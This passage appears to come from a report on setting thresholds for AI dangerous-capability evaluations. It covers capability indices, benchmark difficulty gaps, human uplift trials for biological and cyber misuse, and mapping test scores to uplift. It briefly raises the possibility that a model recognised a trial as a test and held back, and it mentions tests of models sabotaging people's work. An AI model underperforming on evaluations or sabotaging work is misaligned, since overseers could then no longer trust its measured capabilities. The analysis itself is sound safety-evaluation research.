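By this measure, the gain near the ceiling is six and a half times the gain in the middle. A rise from 0% has no finite size, because the curve never reaches zero. Epoch AI enters a score of zero as 0.1%, but the first two rows show how much the size of the gain depends on whether the true starting rate was 0.1% or 1%. Near either end, small errors in a score become large errors in index points, which is why Epoch AI fits many benchmarks together instead of converting one score at a time.

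### What the index repairs and what it leaves open

The index reduces floor and ceiling effects because a model with little room left to improve on one benchmark can still gain on others. Using a version built from cybersecurity tests, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The ranking also agrees well with other measures. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar scale to a different mix of benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's order for 74 models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 with Arena ratings, which come from people voting between two models' answers. These correlations are good evidence about the order of the models but weak evidence about the distances between them. Lewis found that even the models' rank numbers, which contain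 no information about distance, correlate with the index at about 0.97.

The distances depend largely on the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. A rise from 93% to 98% represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 55% on the straight line, but a gain six and a half times as large on the S-shaped curve, and the data are about equally compatible with both. Lewis adds that the formula also requires the curve to have the same basic shape for every benchmark, which there is no good reason to expect for tests as different as chess puzzles and coding.

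The estimated rate of progress also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the estimate ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year on their original scale. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. This affects anyone who tracks the slope of an index, as Anthropic does with its own version.

In one analysis, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 unit and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6, although many users had felt the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that data on the older models were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller. Lewis thinks the distances simply reflect the modelling assumptions. These explanations can't be tested against each other without an outside measure of what the models could do.

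Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the index's scale linear, in the sense that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A five-point gain could therefore mean going from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty, and the extra harm might scale with the points, the hours or neither.

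Epoch AI scales its indices for individual fields, such as cybersecurity, to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these indices can reveal a sudden jump but can't show whether one field is improving faster than another over the long run. This limit applies to the current cybersecurity version, for which Epoch AI added 34 cyber benchmarks.

### Improvements that fall between the questions

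Even with a perfect scale, a test can miss an improvement if it has no questions at the right difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) proves a strict version of this. It places a benchmark's questions on a line from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and finds the widest gap with no questions. If a model improves only within a range no wider than that gap, then in the worst case no statistical test can detect the improvement better than chance, however often the developer repeats the questions. If the range is wider than the gap, enough repetition will reveal the improvement.

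Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. HumanEval, a programming test, had a gap of 0.165 despite its 164 problems. None of the 25 was designed to test for dangerous capabilities, but several short agent tests had large gaps, and dangerous capability tests are often short too.

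The worst case, in which an improvement falls entirely within a range of difficulty that no question covers, is probably uncommon. In the item response model that Sun and colleagues used to estimate difficulty, greater ability raises the chance of success on every question, so any improvement also affects questions outside that range. The worst case requires that model to fail, for example because a new skill helps with one kind of problem and nothing easier or harder. That is a real possibility for a dangerous capability that depends on a single bottleneck.

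Developers can fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty by writing new questions. Sun and colleagues had an AI model rewrite existing questions to target the missing difficulty levels. Adding three such questions to each of eight benchmarks shrank the combined width of the three largest gaps by a third on average. However, *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions spread widely in difficulty cover a wider range of ability than a thousand of similar difficulty, but measure it less precisely. A developer mainly worried about one capability threshold should therefore put most of its questions near that level.

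Averages can also conceal changes on questions that the test does contain, as the comparisons of successive models showed. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, published in July, cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median net change was under one point across 32 comparisons, while the median movement per question, up or down, was nearly seven. (Some of that movement may be chance, since changes counted without their direction can't cancel.)

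Reynolds also describes a case that any measure of change would miss. Two sets of 100 questions both show no change, but ten questions in one set have a high expected loss throughout. A developer looking only for changes would treat the two sets as equally safe.

### A threshold for each starting score

A change threshold doesn't need an interval scale if it applies to only one starting score. Experts can judge whether a rise from 52% to 57% should alter the decision by looking at what models at each level can do. The scale needs equal intervals only if the developer applies the same five-point threshold to other starting scores. The FDA already lets drug companies set different thresholds for patients who start at different scores, and AI developers have at least as much reason to do so.

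Ideally, experts would make this judgement at several points on the scale. Until they have, a developer could use the S-shaped curve to convert the five-point change at 50% into equivalent changes at other starting scores, as long as it treats the results as a convention. The table compares these converted values with the minimal detectable change when each model answers a separate set of 200 questions.

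| Starting score | Rise equivalent to 50% → 55% | Minimal detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 50% | 5.0 points | 9.8 points |
| 93% | 1.2 points | 5.0 points |

The smallest detectable change in score shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%, but the rise that represents the same gain in capability shrinks faster. Detecting that rise from a starting score of 5% or 93% would take more than four times as many questions as from 50%. These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough near 0% and 100%.

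Few developers will write that many questions, so near the ends of the scale they should rely less on how much the score rose. If no earlier model could complete a task, a single verified success should lead to a fuller assessment. Testing the task's steps separately can give earlier warning. Once models approach the ceiling, the developer needs a harder test before it evaluates the next model, because a score that stays at 93% is poor evidence that capability hasn't changed.

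## How much extra help to an attacker counts as too much

Experts who are asked whether a rise from 52% to 57% matters need something outside the test to judge it by. The leading candidate is uplift in trials with people, which Vaccaro and colleagues express as a ratio:

*U* = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI.

If 5% of people complete a task unaided and 15% complete it with a model, the uplift, *U*, is the ratio of the two rates, or 3. The smallest uplift of concern is the lowest value of *U* that would justify a different decision about a model.

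### Where the ratio misleads

Vaccaro and colleagues favour a ratio because it has no units, so researchers can compare it across tasks. But the ratio depends heavily on how well people do without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer. With AI, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on a virology test and from 16.7% to 77.8% on a coding task. The virology test has the higher ratio (5.4 against 4.7), even though scores on the coding task rose by nearly three times as many percentage points. The trial's headline figure is that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but this appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which makes *U* about 3.4.

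When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio *U* has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as infinite and call this a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, the flag would often appear by chance. If ten unaided people all fail and one of ten assisted people succeeds, *U* is infinite, but even if the model were useless, a single success would fall in the assisted group half the time.

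In many trials, graders score written plans instead of counting successes, and the ratio of two scores depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 10, a rise from 2 to 4 gives a *U* of 2. If the graders renumber the same scale from 0 to 9, the same rise is from 1 to 3 and *U* is 3.

As in medical trials, averages can also hide the participants who matter most. If AI raises one person's score from 25% to 95% and leaves nine others at 25%, *U* is only about 1.3.

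### OpenAI's level of concern in 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial that measured both average scores and the number of people who scored above a fixed level. Fifty biologists with PhDs and fifty students answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Experts graded the accuracy of the answers out of 10. Average scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons.

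OpenAI did not say how large an increase in score would be meaningful. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of increased concern and counted the people who reached it. On almost every task, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without, but again the differences were not statistically significant. Only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the step, but so few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks that comparisons at those levels were uninformative. OpenAI concluded that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and called for research on where to set the threshold. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested GPT-4 without browsing or other tools.

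### Anthropic's bounds of 2.8 and 5

In 2025, Anthropic gave two bounds for this ratio in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the report released with the model. It estimated from an analysis of possible attacks that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the added risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. The bounds referred to a "real-world" trial, in which people would also need materials, equipment, persistence and practical skill. Anthropic applied them to written plans as well, and described this as conservative because a written plan is a much weaker stand-in for an attack than such a trial.

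Anthropic kept both bounds in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Model and participants | Average score without AI | Average score with AI | *U* |
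|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to that threshold to rule out needing ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company released the model with those safeguards as a precaution, partly because some outside testers found it qualitatively different from earlier models.

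The statistics support that caution. For Opus 4, Anthropic reported averages of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the assisted group. Even on the most favourable reading, that those margins are standard deviations, a 95% interval for *U* with nine people per group runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If the control group had averaged 22% and the assisted group's score had stayed the same, *U* would have been above 2.8.

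The assisted group could not have reached the fivefold upper bound in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score for every assisted participant would give a *U* of only 4. Anthropic offered "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" as an alternative. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the assisted group would have had to average 105%. If it means an average score of 80%, which Anthropic had registered in advance as a sign of ASL-3 capability in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, the effective upper bound was a *U* of 3.2.

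The ratio also changed with the marking scheme. Deloitte's updated rubric lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift from 2.1 to 1.53, but the bounds stayed the same. If the scores for Opus 4 differed between rubrics in the same proportion, its uplift would have been about 3.5 under the old one. A bound on a ratio of grades therefore means little without the rubric used to assign the grades.

Every plan in both groups contained critical failures, so the ratio of 2.53 compares the quality of unworkable plans, and the ratio of success rates is undefined (zero divided by zero). It also isn't clear that applying the real-world bounds to written plans was conservative. If an attack has two independent stages and a model makes success at each 2.5 times as likely, it makes completing both 6.25 times as likely.

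Other rules would have classed the result differently. For example, Gupta and colleagues require an increase of 10% of the scale for material uplift, and Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 points, nearly four times that much.

Anthropic has not published the calculation behind 2.8 and 5. It said it was withholding details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts at misuse, and it listed the number of potential attackers among its uncertainties.

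### What later system cards did

Anthropic soon moved away from these bounds. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists no trial with human participants among its biological tests. According to Vaccaro and colleagues' review of published trials, Anthropic used a different task for Claude Opus 4.5, reconstructing a virus on paper, and reported a *U* of 1.97. Opus 4 had a *U* of 1.82 on that task, compared with 2.53 on the acquisition plan.

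Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) replaced the ratio with a count of critical failures. Biologists with PhDs wrote protocols for a difficult virology procedure, and graders checked each one at 18 points where a mistake would guarantee failure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group using Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The 12 people in that group averaged 4.3, and the best protocol had two.

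Counting failures avoids dividing by a small baseline and measures how far people are from a working protocol, but the result is still an average. If a group averaged 2.5 failures and each of the 18 mistakes were equally likely and independent, about 7% of its members would write a protocol with no critical failures, yet the group's result would not count as notable.

In a second task, participants planned a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders judged it both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, but none of the ten participants produced such a plan. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A median of 2 would be a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer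 than three, would suggest that the model could help create new weapons. The median was 2, and no expert gave a 4.

These standards are closer to an expert's judgement of importance than a ratio of grades is, but they rest on few people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three judging chemical weapons. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against new weapons to its Mythos and Fable 5 models even though it found that the models had not reached the threshold for those protections. It proposes warning levels below each threshold, based on how much a model reduces the bottlenecks an attacker faces.

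### A laboratory trial with novices

A written plan can't show whether a person could carry it out, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stood in for the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

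Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, so *U* was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to the results of all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it suggests a modest benefit. The AI group's lead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked suggests the same. A novice with more than eight weeks might turn that progress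 into completed tasks.

The trial provides good evidence against fivefold uplift from these models for novices like its participants. It barely excludes 2.8-fold uplift. Another standard formula puts the upper end of the main interval at 2.83 instead of 2.62, and one more success in the AI group would have taken it past 2.8 by either formula. The trial could not exclude a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they actually saw without AI, they had about a 36% chance of detecting 1.9-fold uplift and a 73% chance of detecting 2.7-fold uplift.

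Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Models have also improved greatly since the summer of 2025.

### Planning a trial around the smallest uplift of concern

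Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the smallest uplift of concern before a trial, such as a *U* of 5 or more, and recruit enough people to detect it 95% of the time. They also recommend testing the model alone, as well as people with and without it, to show whether assisted people add anything or just pass on the model's answers. If a trial finds no significant uplift, they want an equivalence test, which checks whether the uplift is small enough to ignore.

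The number of people needed depends on both the uplift and the unaided success rate. The approximate numbers for each group, at the usual 5% significance level, are:

| Smallest uplift of concern | 1% succeed unaided | 6.6% succeed unaided | 25% succeed unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3,800 | 530 | 90 |
| 2.8 times | 1,500 | 200 | 26 |
| 5 times | 470 | 53 | impossible |

The laboratory trial was therefore large enough to detect fivefold uplift, but it would have needed more than twice as many people to detect 2.8-fold uplift reliably. (These figures use the normal approximation, so they are rough.)

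Vaccaro and colleagues offer fivefold uplift only as an example and don't derive it. It looks too high as a smallest uplift of concern, because in Anthropic's analysis the added risk is already significant at fivefold uplift and is clearly acceptable only up to 2.8 times. A trial designed to detect fivefold uplift could easily miss a threefold uplift, which is above the clearly acceptable range. None of the trials with published ratios in Vaccaro and colleagues' review found a *U* as high as 2.8, but many had too few participants to rule it out.

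### Working back from expected harm

Anthropic's bounds presumably came from some estimate of how uplift turns into harm. A simple version multiplies four factors:

expected harm = capable actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 50 people in the world have the means and the will to attempt an attack, and each tries once in 50 years, which makes one attempt a year. Without AI, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is then 1 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. If a model multiplies the chance of success by *U* and changes nothing else, it adds 10 × (*U* − 1) deaths a year. If society will tolerate at most 20 added deaths a year, then

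smallest uplift of concern = 1 + tolerable added harm / expected harm without AI = 1 + 20/10 = 3.

All these numbers are invented. Changing one at a time shows how much the answer depends on them:

| Change in assumptions | Smallest uplift of concern |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Half as many attempts per actor | 5 |
| Twice as many capable actors | 2 |
| Ten times the unaided chance of success | 1.2 |
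| One-tenth of the damage per success | 21 |

The four factors are multiplied, so a tenfold error in any of them has the same effect on the product. If each is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. The smallest uplift of concern could then be anywhere from 1.2 to 19.

In this model, an uplift of 5 adds only 2.2 times as much harm as an uplift of 2.8. If Anthropic's bounds came from a similar calculation, an error of that size in the number of attackers could turn an acceptable uplift into a significant one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that confident quantitative statements about expected catastrophic damage are not currently feasible. The bounds are better read as rough orders of magnitude, too imprecise to distinguish an uplift of 2.53 from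 one of 2.8.

An uplift trial also measures only one of the four factors. A model that doubles the chance of success has a *U* of 2, below the example's threshold of 3. If it also doubles the number of people who try, expected harm rises from 10 deaths a year to 40, and the 30 added deaths exceed the tolerable 20.

The added harm depends on the difference between the aided and unaided success rates, so a *U* of 3 means little unless we know the unaided rate. In the example, the dangerous change is a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, or 0.2 percentage points. A trial would need about 13,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. Researchers instead use easier tasks, on which more people succeed, and hope the ratio will be the same for a real attack, but there is little evidence that it will be. The two 2026 trials with novices found a *U* of about 3.4 for problems at a computer and 0.79 in the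 laboratory, though they used different participants and may have used different models.

### Who should set the level

In medicine, patients set the minimal important difference because they live with the result and can report whether they feel better. The public would live with the result of a biological attack, so they have a strong claim to decide how much added risk is tolerable, but nobody can tell from experience whether a 2.8-fold improvement in a written plan is important. The patient's role therefore has to be split between deciding how much added harm is tolerable, which is a question of values, and estimating how much uplift would cause that harm, which is a question of fact.

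Domain experts are best placed to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, where those people usually fail, and whether a model would get them past that point. But their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Their estimates may also differ widely, so a panel of three or ten can make experts seem to agree more than they do.

Developers have mostly set the level themselves so far. They know their models best and can act quickly, but they profit from releasing them, and they also interpret the thresholds they set. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to models that can "significantly help" certain attackers. In the Mythos Preview card, the company acknowledged that many models already do so on a very literal reading. It said this reading did not match the risks it had in mind, and that it would probably revise the wording. The explanation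 is reasonable, since almost any useful tool helps a biologist work faster. But an outside body should be able to check such a reinterpretation, particularly when it favours the developer.

Letting each company set the level also makes results hard to compare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI and Meta had published trials of earlier models. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set uplift ratios that trigger a mandatory review. A regulator can act for the public, as a company or a panel of virologists can't, and can examine a confidential threat model without publishing it. But because the ratio depends so much on the task, a regulator would do better to set the tolerable added harm and have independent experts work out the uplift for each trial. Where no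 regulator has done this, a developer should fix its smallest uplift of concern before the trial and publish the added harm it would tolerate, even if it keeps the details of possible attacks secret.

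## Translating a dangerous amount of help into a test score

The laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks, and by the time its results appeared in 2026, developers had released newer models. *BioTIER* (2026), which describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, calls uplift studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained". Developers therefore base most decisions on automated tests, so a developer that has chosen a smallest uplift of concern still has to find the matching test score. It could use medicine's anchor-based method, with trial results as the anchor.

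### Linking scores to uplift

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect models that have both a score on the test and an uplift result from a trial with people.
2. Check that scores and uplift are correlated. Medical researchers usually require a correlation of at least 0.3.
3. Fit a relation. This can be a line that predicts uplift from the score, or a cut-off that separates models above the smallest uplift of concern from the rest.
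4. Find the score at which uplift reaches the smallest uplift of concern, and calculate the uncertainty. Subtracting the reference model's score gives the change threshold.

The trials in the first step must use similar tasks and users with similar expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates across written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. It also recommends separate figures for users with different levels of expertise. A developer therefore can't plot results from novices doing laboratory work on the same graph as results from biologists writing plans.

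The figures in this example are invented. Researchers have given eight models the virology test and measured the uplift from each in similar trials.

| Model | Test score | Uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 1.1 |
| B | 33% | 0.9 |
| C | 38% | 1.5 |
| D | 43% | 1.2 |
| E | 47% | 2.1 |
| F | 52% | 1.6 |
| G | 56% | 2.4 |
| H | 63% | 2.0 |

The developer's last model was F, its new model scores 58%, and its smallest uplift of concern is 2. The correlation between score and uplift is 0.81, but with only eight models, the 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.96, so the true correlation might be below the medical minimum.

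The average score is 45% and the average uplift is 1.6. The line that best fits the data is

predicted uplift = 1.6 + 0.036 × (score − 45).

The estimated uplift reaches 2 at a score of about 56%, so the change threshold is about 4 points, and the new model's six-point rise exceeds it. But the 95% interval for the crossing point runs from 48% to 90%, so the change threshold could be as high as 38 points. It could also be negative, which would mean that model F had already passed the level of concern.

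The developer also has to choose which uplift to start from. Model F's measured uplift of 1.6 is below the 1.85 that the line predicts for its score. If the developer trusts F's own trial and uses only the slope of the line, uplift has to rise by 0.4, which takes 11 points instead of 4. Using 4 points means assuming that F's shortfall is noise, while using 11 means assuming that it is a real weakness the next model will share.

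The cut-off method does not require fitting a line. Models E, G and H have an uplift of at least 2, the level of concern. A cut-off of 47% identifies all three and wrongly includes only F, which scored 52% but had an uplift below 2 in its own trial. This cut-off gives the largest sum of sensitivity (100%) and specificity (80%). If E's uplift had been 1.9 instead of 2.1, a difference that few trials could detect, the best cut-off would have been 56%.

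| Method | Score at which uplift reaches 2 | Rise from 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Regression line | 56% | 4 points |
| 95% interval for the line | 48% to 90% | −4 to 38 points |
| Regression line, leaving out any one model | 53% to 61% | 1 to 9 points |
| Cut-off | 47% | −5 points |
| Cut-off if E's uplift were 1.9 | 56% | 4 points |

With 32 models, spread out and scattered around the line in the same way, the interval for the change threshold would narrow to about 0 to 10 points. That is still wide, and nobody has comparable trial results for anywhere near that many models.

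Real trials can also be noisier than the invented ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the new model Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and one participant's result was a large outlier. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. A trial that small is weak evidence for this and would be almost useless as a point on the graph.

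### Regression on several benchmarks

Vaccaro and colleagues propose essentially this regression, with several benchmarks in place of one:

*U* ~ β₁*BM*₁ + β₂*BM*₂ + … + βₙ*BM*ₙ,

where each *BM* is a benchmark score and each β is the change in uplift that goes with one more point on it. For biological risk, the benchmarks might be graduate-level biology exams and tests of following instructions. For cyber risk, they might be tests of programming and of writing exploits. Researchers would fit the formula to past trials and use it to forecast the uplift from minor new versions. They would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the forecast passed a preset level.

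This division of labour is sensible because a forecast that is too high leads only to an unnecessary trial. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous, and in the invented example the developer could rarely rule one out. The forecast for the new model is an uplift of 2.1, with a 95% prediction interval from 1.1 to 3.0. The upper end of the interval would fall below 2 only if a model scored less than about 29%, so a developer that insisted on that much confidence would have to run a trial for almost every new model.

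Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted the formula to data, and little data exists. In their review of published trials, no task has uplift ratios for more than three models, all of them Anthropic's. A formula with a constant and two benchmarks would fit any three results perfectly, even if the benchmarks were unrelated to uplift.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, beside uplift results for seven models. Only two have a number for both. Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% and had an uplift of 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 38% and had an uplift of 1.97. (They also pair GPT-4o with a trial that found no significant uplift, but according to Gupta and colleagues that trial covered models from the summer of 2023, before GPT-4o existed.)

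A line through those two points has uplift rising by 0.05 for each percentage point of score. It predicts an uplift of about 2.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 42%. But Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor, and people using it made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were so small that chance could explain both the earlier rise and the fall. They add that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the trial as a test and held back. In either case, the existing data can't establish a linear relationship between score and uplift.

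### Capability levels and whole deployments

Other proposals start from the test or the deployment instead of trials. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how the company, which tests AI models for security risks, turns many results into one number. Its testers group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a preset rate, such as 10%.

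Suppose a model succeeds on 25% of tasks at level 3 and 8% at level 4. Its success rate falls to 10% at about level 3.9, which is its capability level. If its successor succeeds on 15% of tasks at level 4 and 2% at level 5, the successor's capability level is about 4.4. The developer can say that the new model can sometimes do harder tasks, which an average score would not show.

To decide whether half a level matters, Irregular relies on separate threat models. Each lists the combinations of skills that would make an attack possible, and an AI model poses the risk if it has every skill in at least one combination. For instance, the ability to write deceptive emails is irrelevant on its own to a fully autonomous attack on a large corporate network, but the risk changes dramatically if the model can also do basic exploitation and move from one computer to another. Adding up weighted benchmark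 scores, as in the regression, would miss this because a small gain in the one missing skill can matter more than a large gain in the others. Irregular left the mapping from capability levels to risk thresholds for future work.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who worked on evaluations with a team at Anthropic, found such combinations hard to defend. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) says the team considered thresholds that required a certain level of hacking plus certain levels of planning and social engineering, but combining them became "really a big mess". The team instead tested whether models could sabotage people's work in fairly realistic settings. It then used the results of single interactions to simulate hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year's deployment, and worked backwards to what the thresholds should be.

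Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has 200,000 opportunities a year to sabotage a decision. If a single success would be catastrophic and the developer will accept a 1% chance of one each year, the success rate must be below 1 in 20 million, which no practical test could confirm. If serious harm would take 1,000 successes, the average rate only has to stay below 0.5%, which a test with a few thousand trials could check. The threshold therefore depends mainly on how much damage one success does, which the test can't measure. Duvenaud acknowledged that the new tests still did not show exactly where to set thresholds.

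### Studies that tested a link

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) tested whether better models give people more help with ordinary work by giving 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no model. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. This is good evidence that help can increase with test scores, although the study measured computing power, which usually raises test scores, and not the scores themselves.

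A second experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), complicates the result. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and again used 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%. When the models worked alone, the quality of their output rose steadily with computing power. When people worked with a model, their average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7, but using a better model didn't raise it further.

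If a dangerous task behaved like this, an analyst who anchored on quality would find no link between score and quality, so no rise in score would ever reach the level of concern, while one who anchored on time would find a link. The right anchor depends on the attack. Speed matters greatly to a criminal who attacks thousands of companies but less to a novice who can't complete a laboratory step at any speed. Participants had only a text chat with limited tools, so better tools might have let them benefit more from the stronger models.

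In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found hardly any link between how well models did alone and how well people did when using them. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify possible causes and decide what to do. Three models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Many users left out important symptoms or ignored correct suggestions.

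Bean and colleagues also compared these results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Results from simulated users, played by an AI model, correlated only weakly with those from real users. However, the exam comparison covers three models and ten scenarios. It mainly tests whether a model's users do better on topics where the model scores higher, and three models are too few to show whether a much better model would help users more.

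No study appears to have tested the link between a model's test score and the help it gives across many models for a dangerous task. Evidence from ordinary work suggests the link could be strong for some tasks and absent for others, so a developer would have to test it separately for each threat.

### Expert judgement

Experts can give an answer much sooner than a trial. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says a direct mapping from capability to risk would be desirable, but relies on experts to link the two. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of successfully creating and deploying malware without AI, then showed them five puzzles of increasing difficulty.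 For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve.

The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly all the puzzles. They worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the puzzles showed. One thought a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought isolated puzzles were a poor guide to the messy work of building malware.

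If the smallest uplift of concern is 2, the chance of success has to reach 50%. The more worried group's estimates passed 50% between a puzzle that took the fastest human team about two hours and one that took about four. At the low end of the overall range, the chance would stay below 50% even with a model that had mastered the benchmark, so no score would count as dangerous. These estimates come from only seven experts, and the researchers dropped two of them for misreading the question.

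A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered nine kinds of attack. Nine experts worked on one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business. Each had to give 50 estimates in a process that takes weeks or months. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at each step, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates were therefore least certain for the most capable models. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

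In both studies, the experts knew what the model had achieved on the benchmark and based their risk estimates on it. Their estimates therefore translate the score into risk but can't show that the score predicts risk. Some participants in the smaller study also said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

To provide an independent anchor, experts would have to judge, in random order, transcripts of people working with different models, without knowing the models or their scores. Gupta and colleagues' blind grading of attack plans came close. Even so, the result depended on what the experts judged. Good instructions add little if people could have found them anyway, and although the experts sometimes rated the instructions as good as an expert's in several fields, only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

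### Professionals' scores and observed attacks

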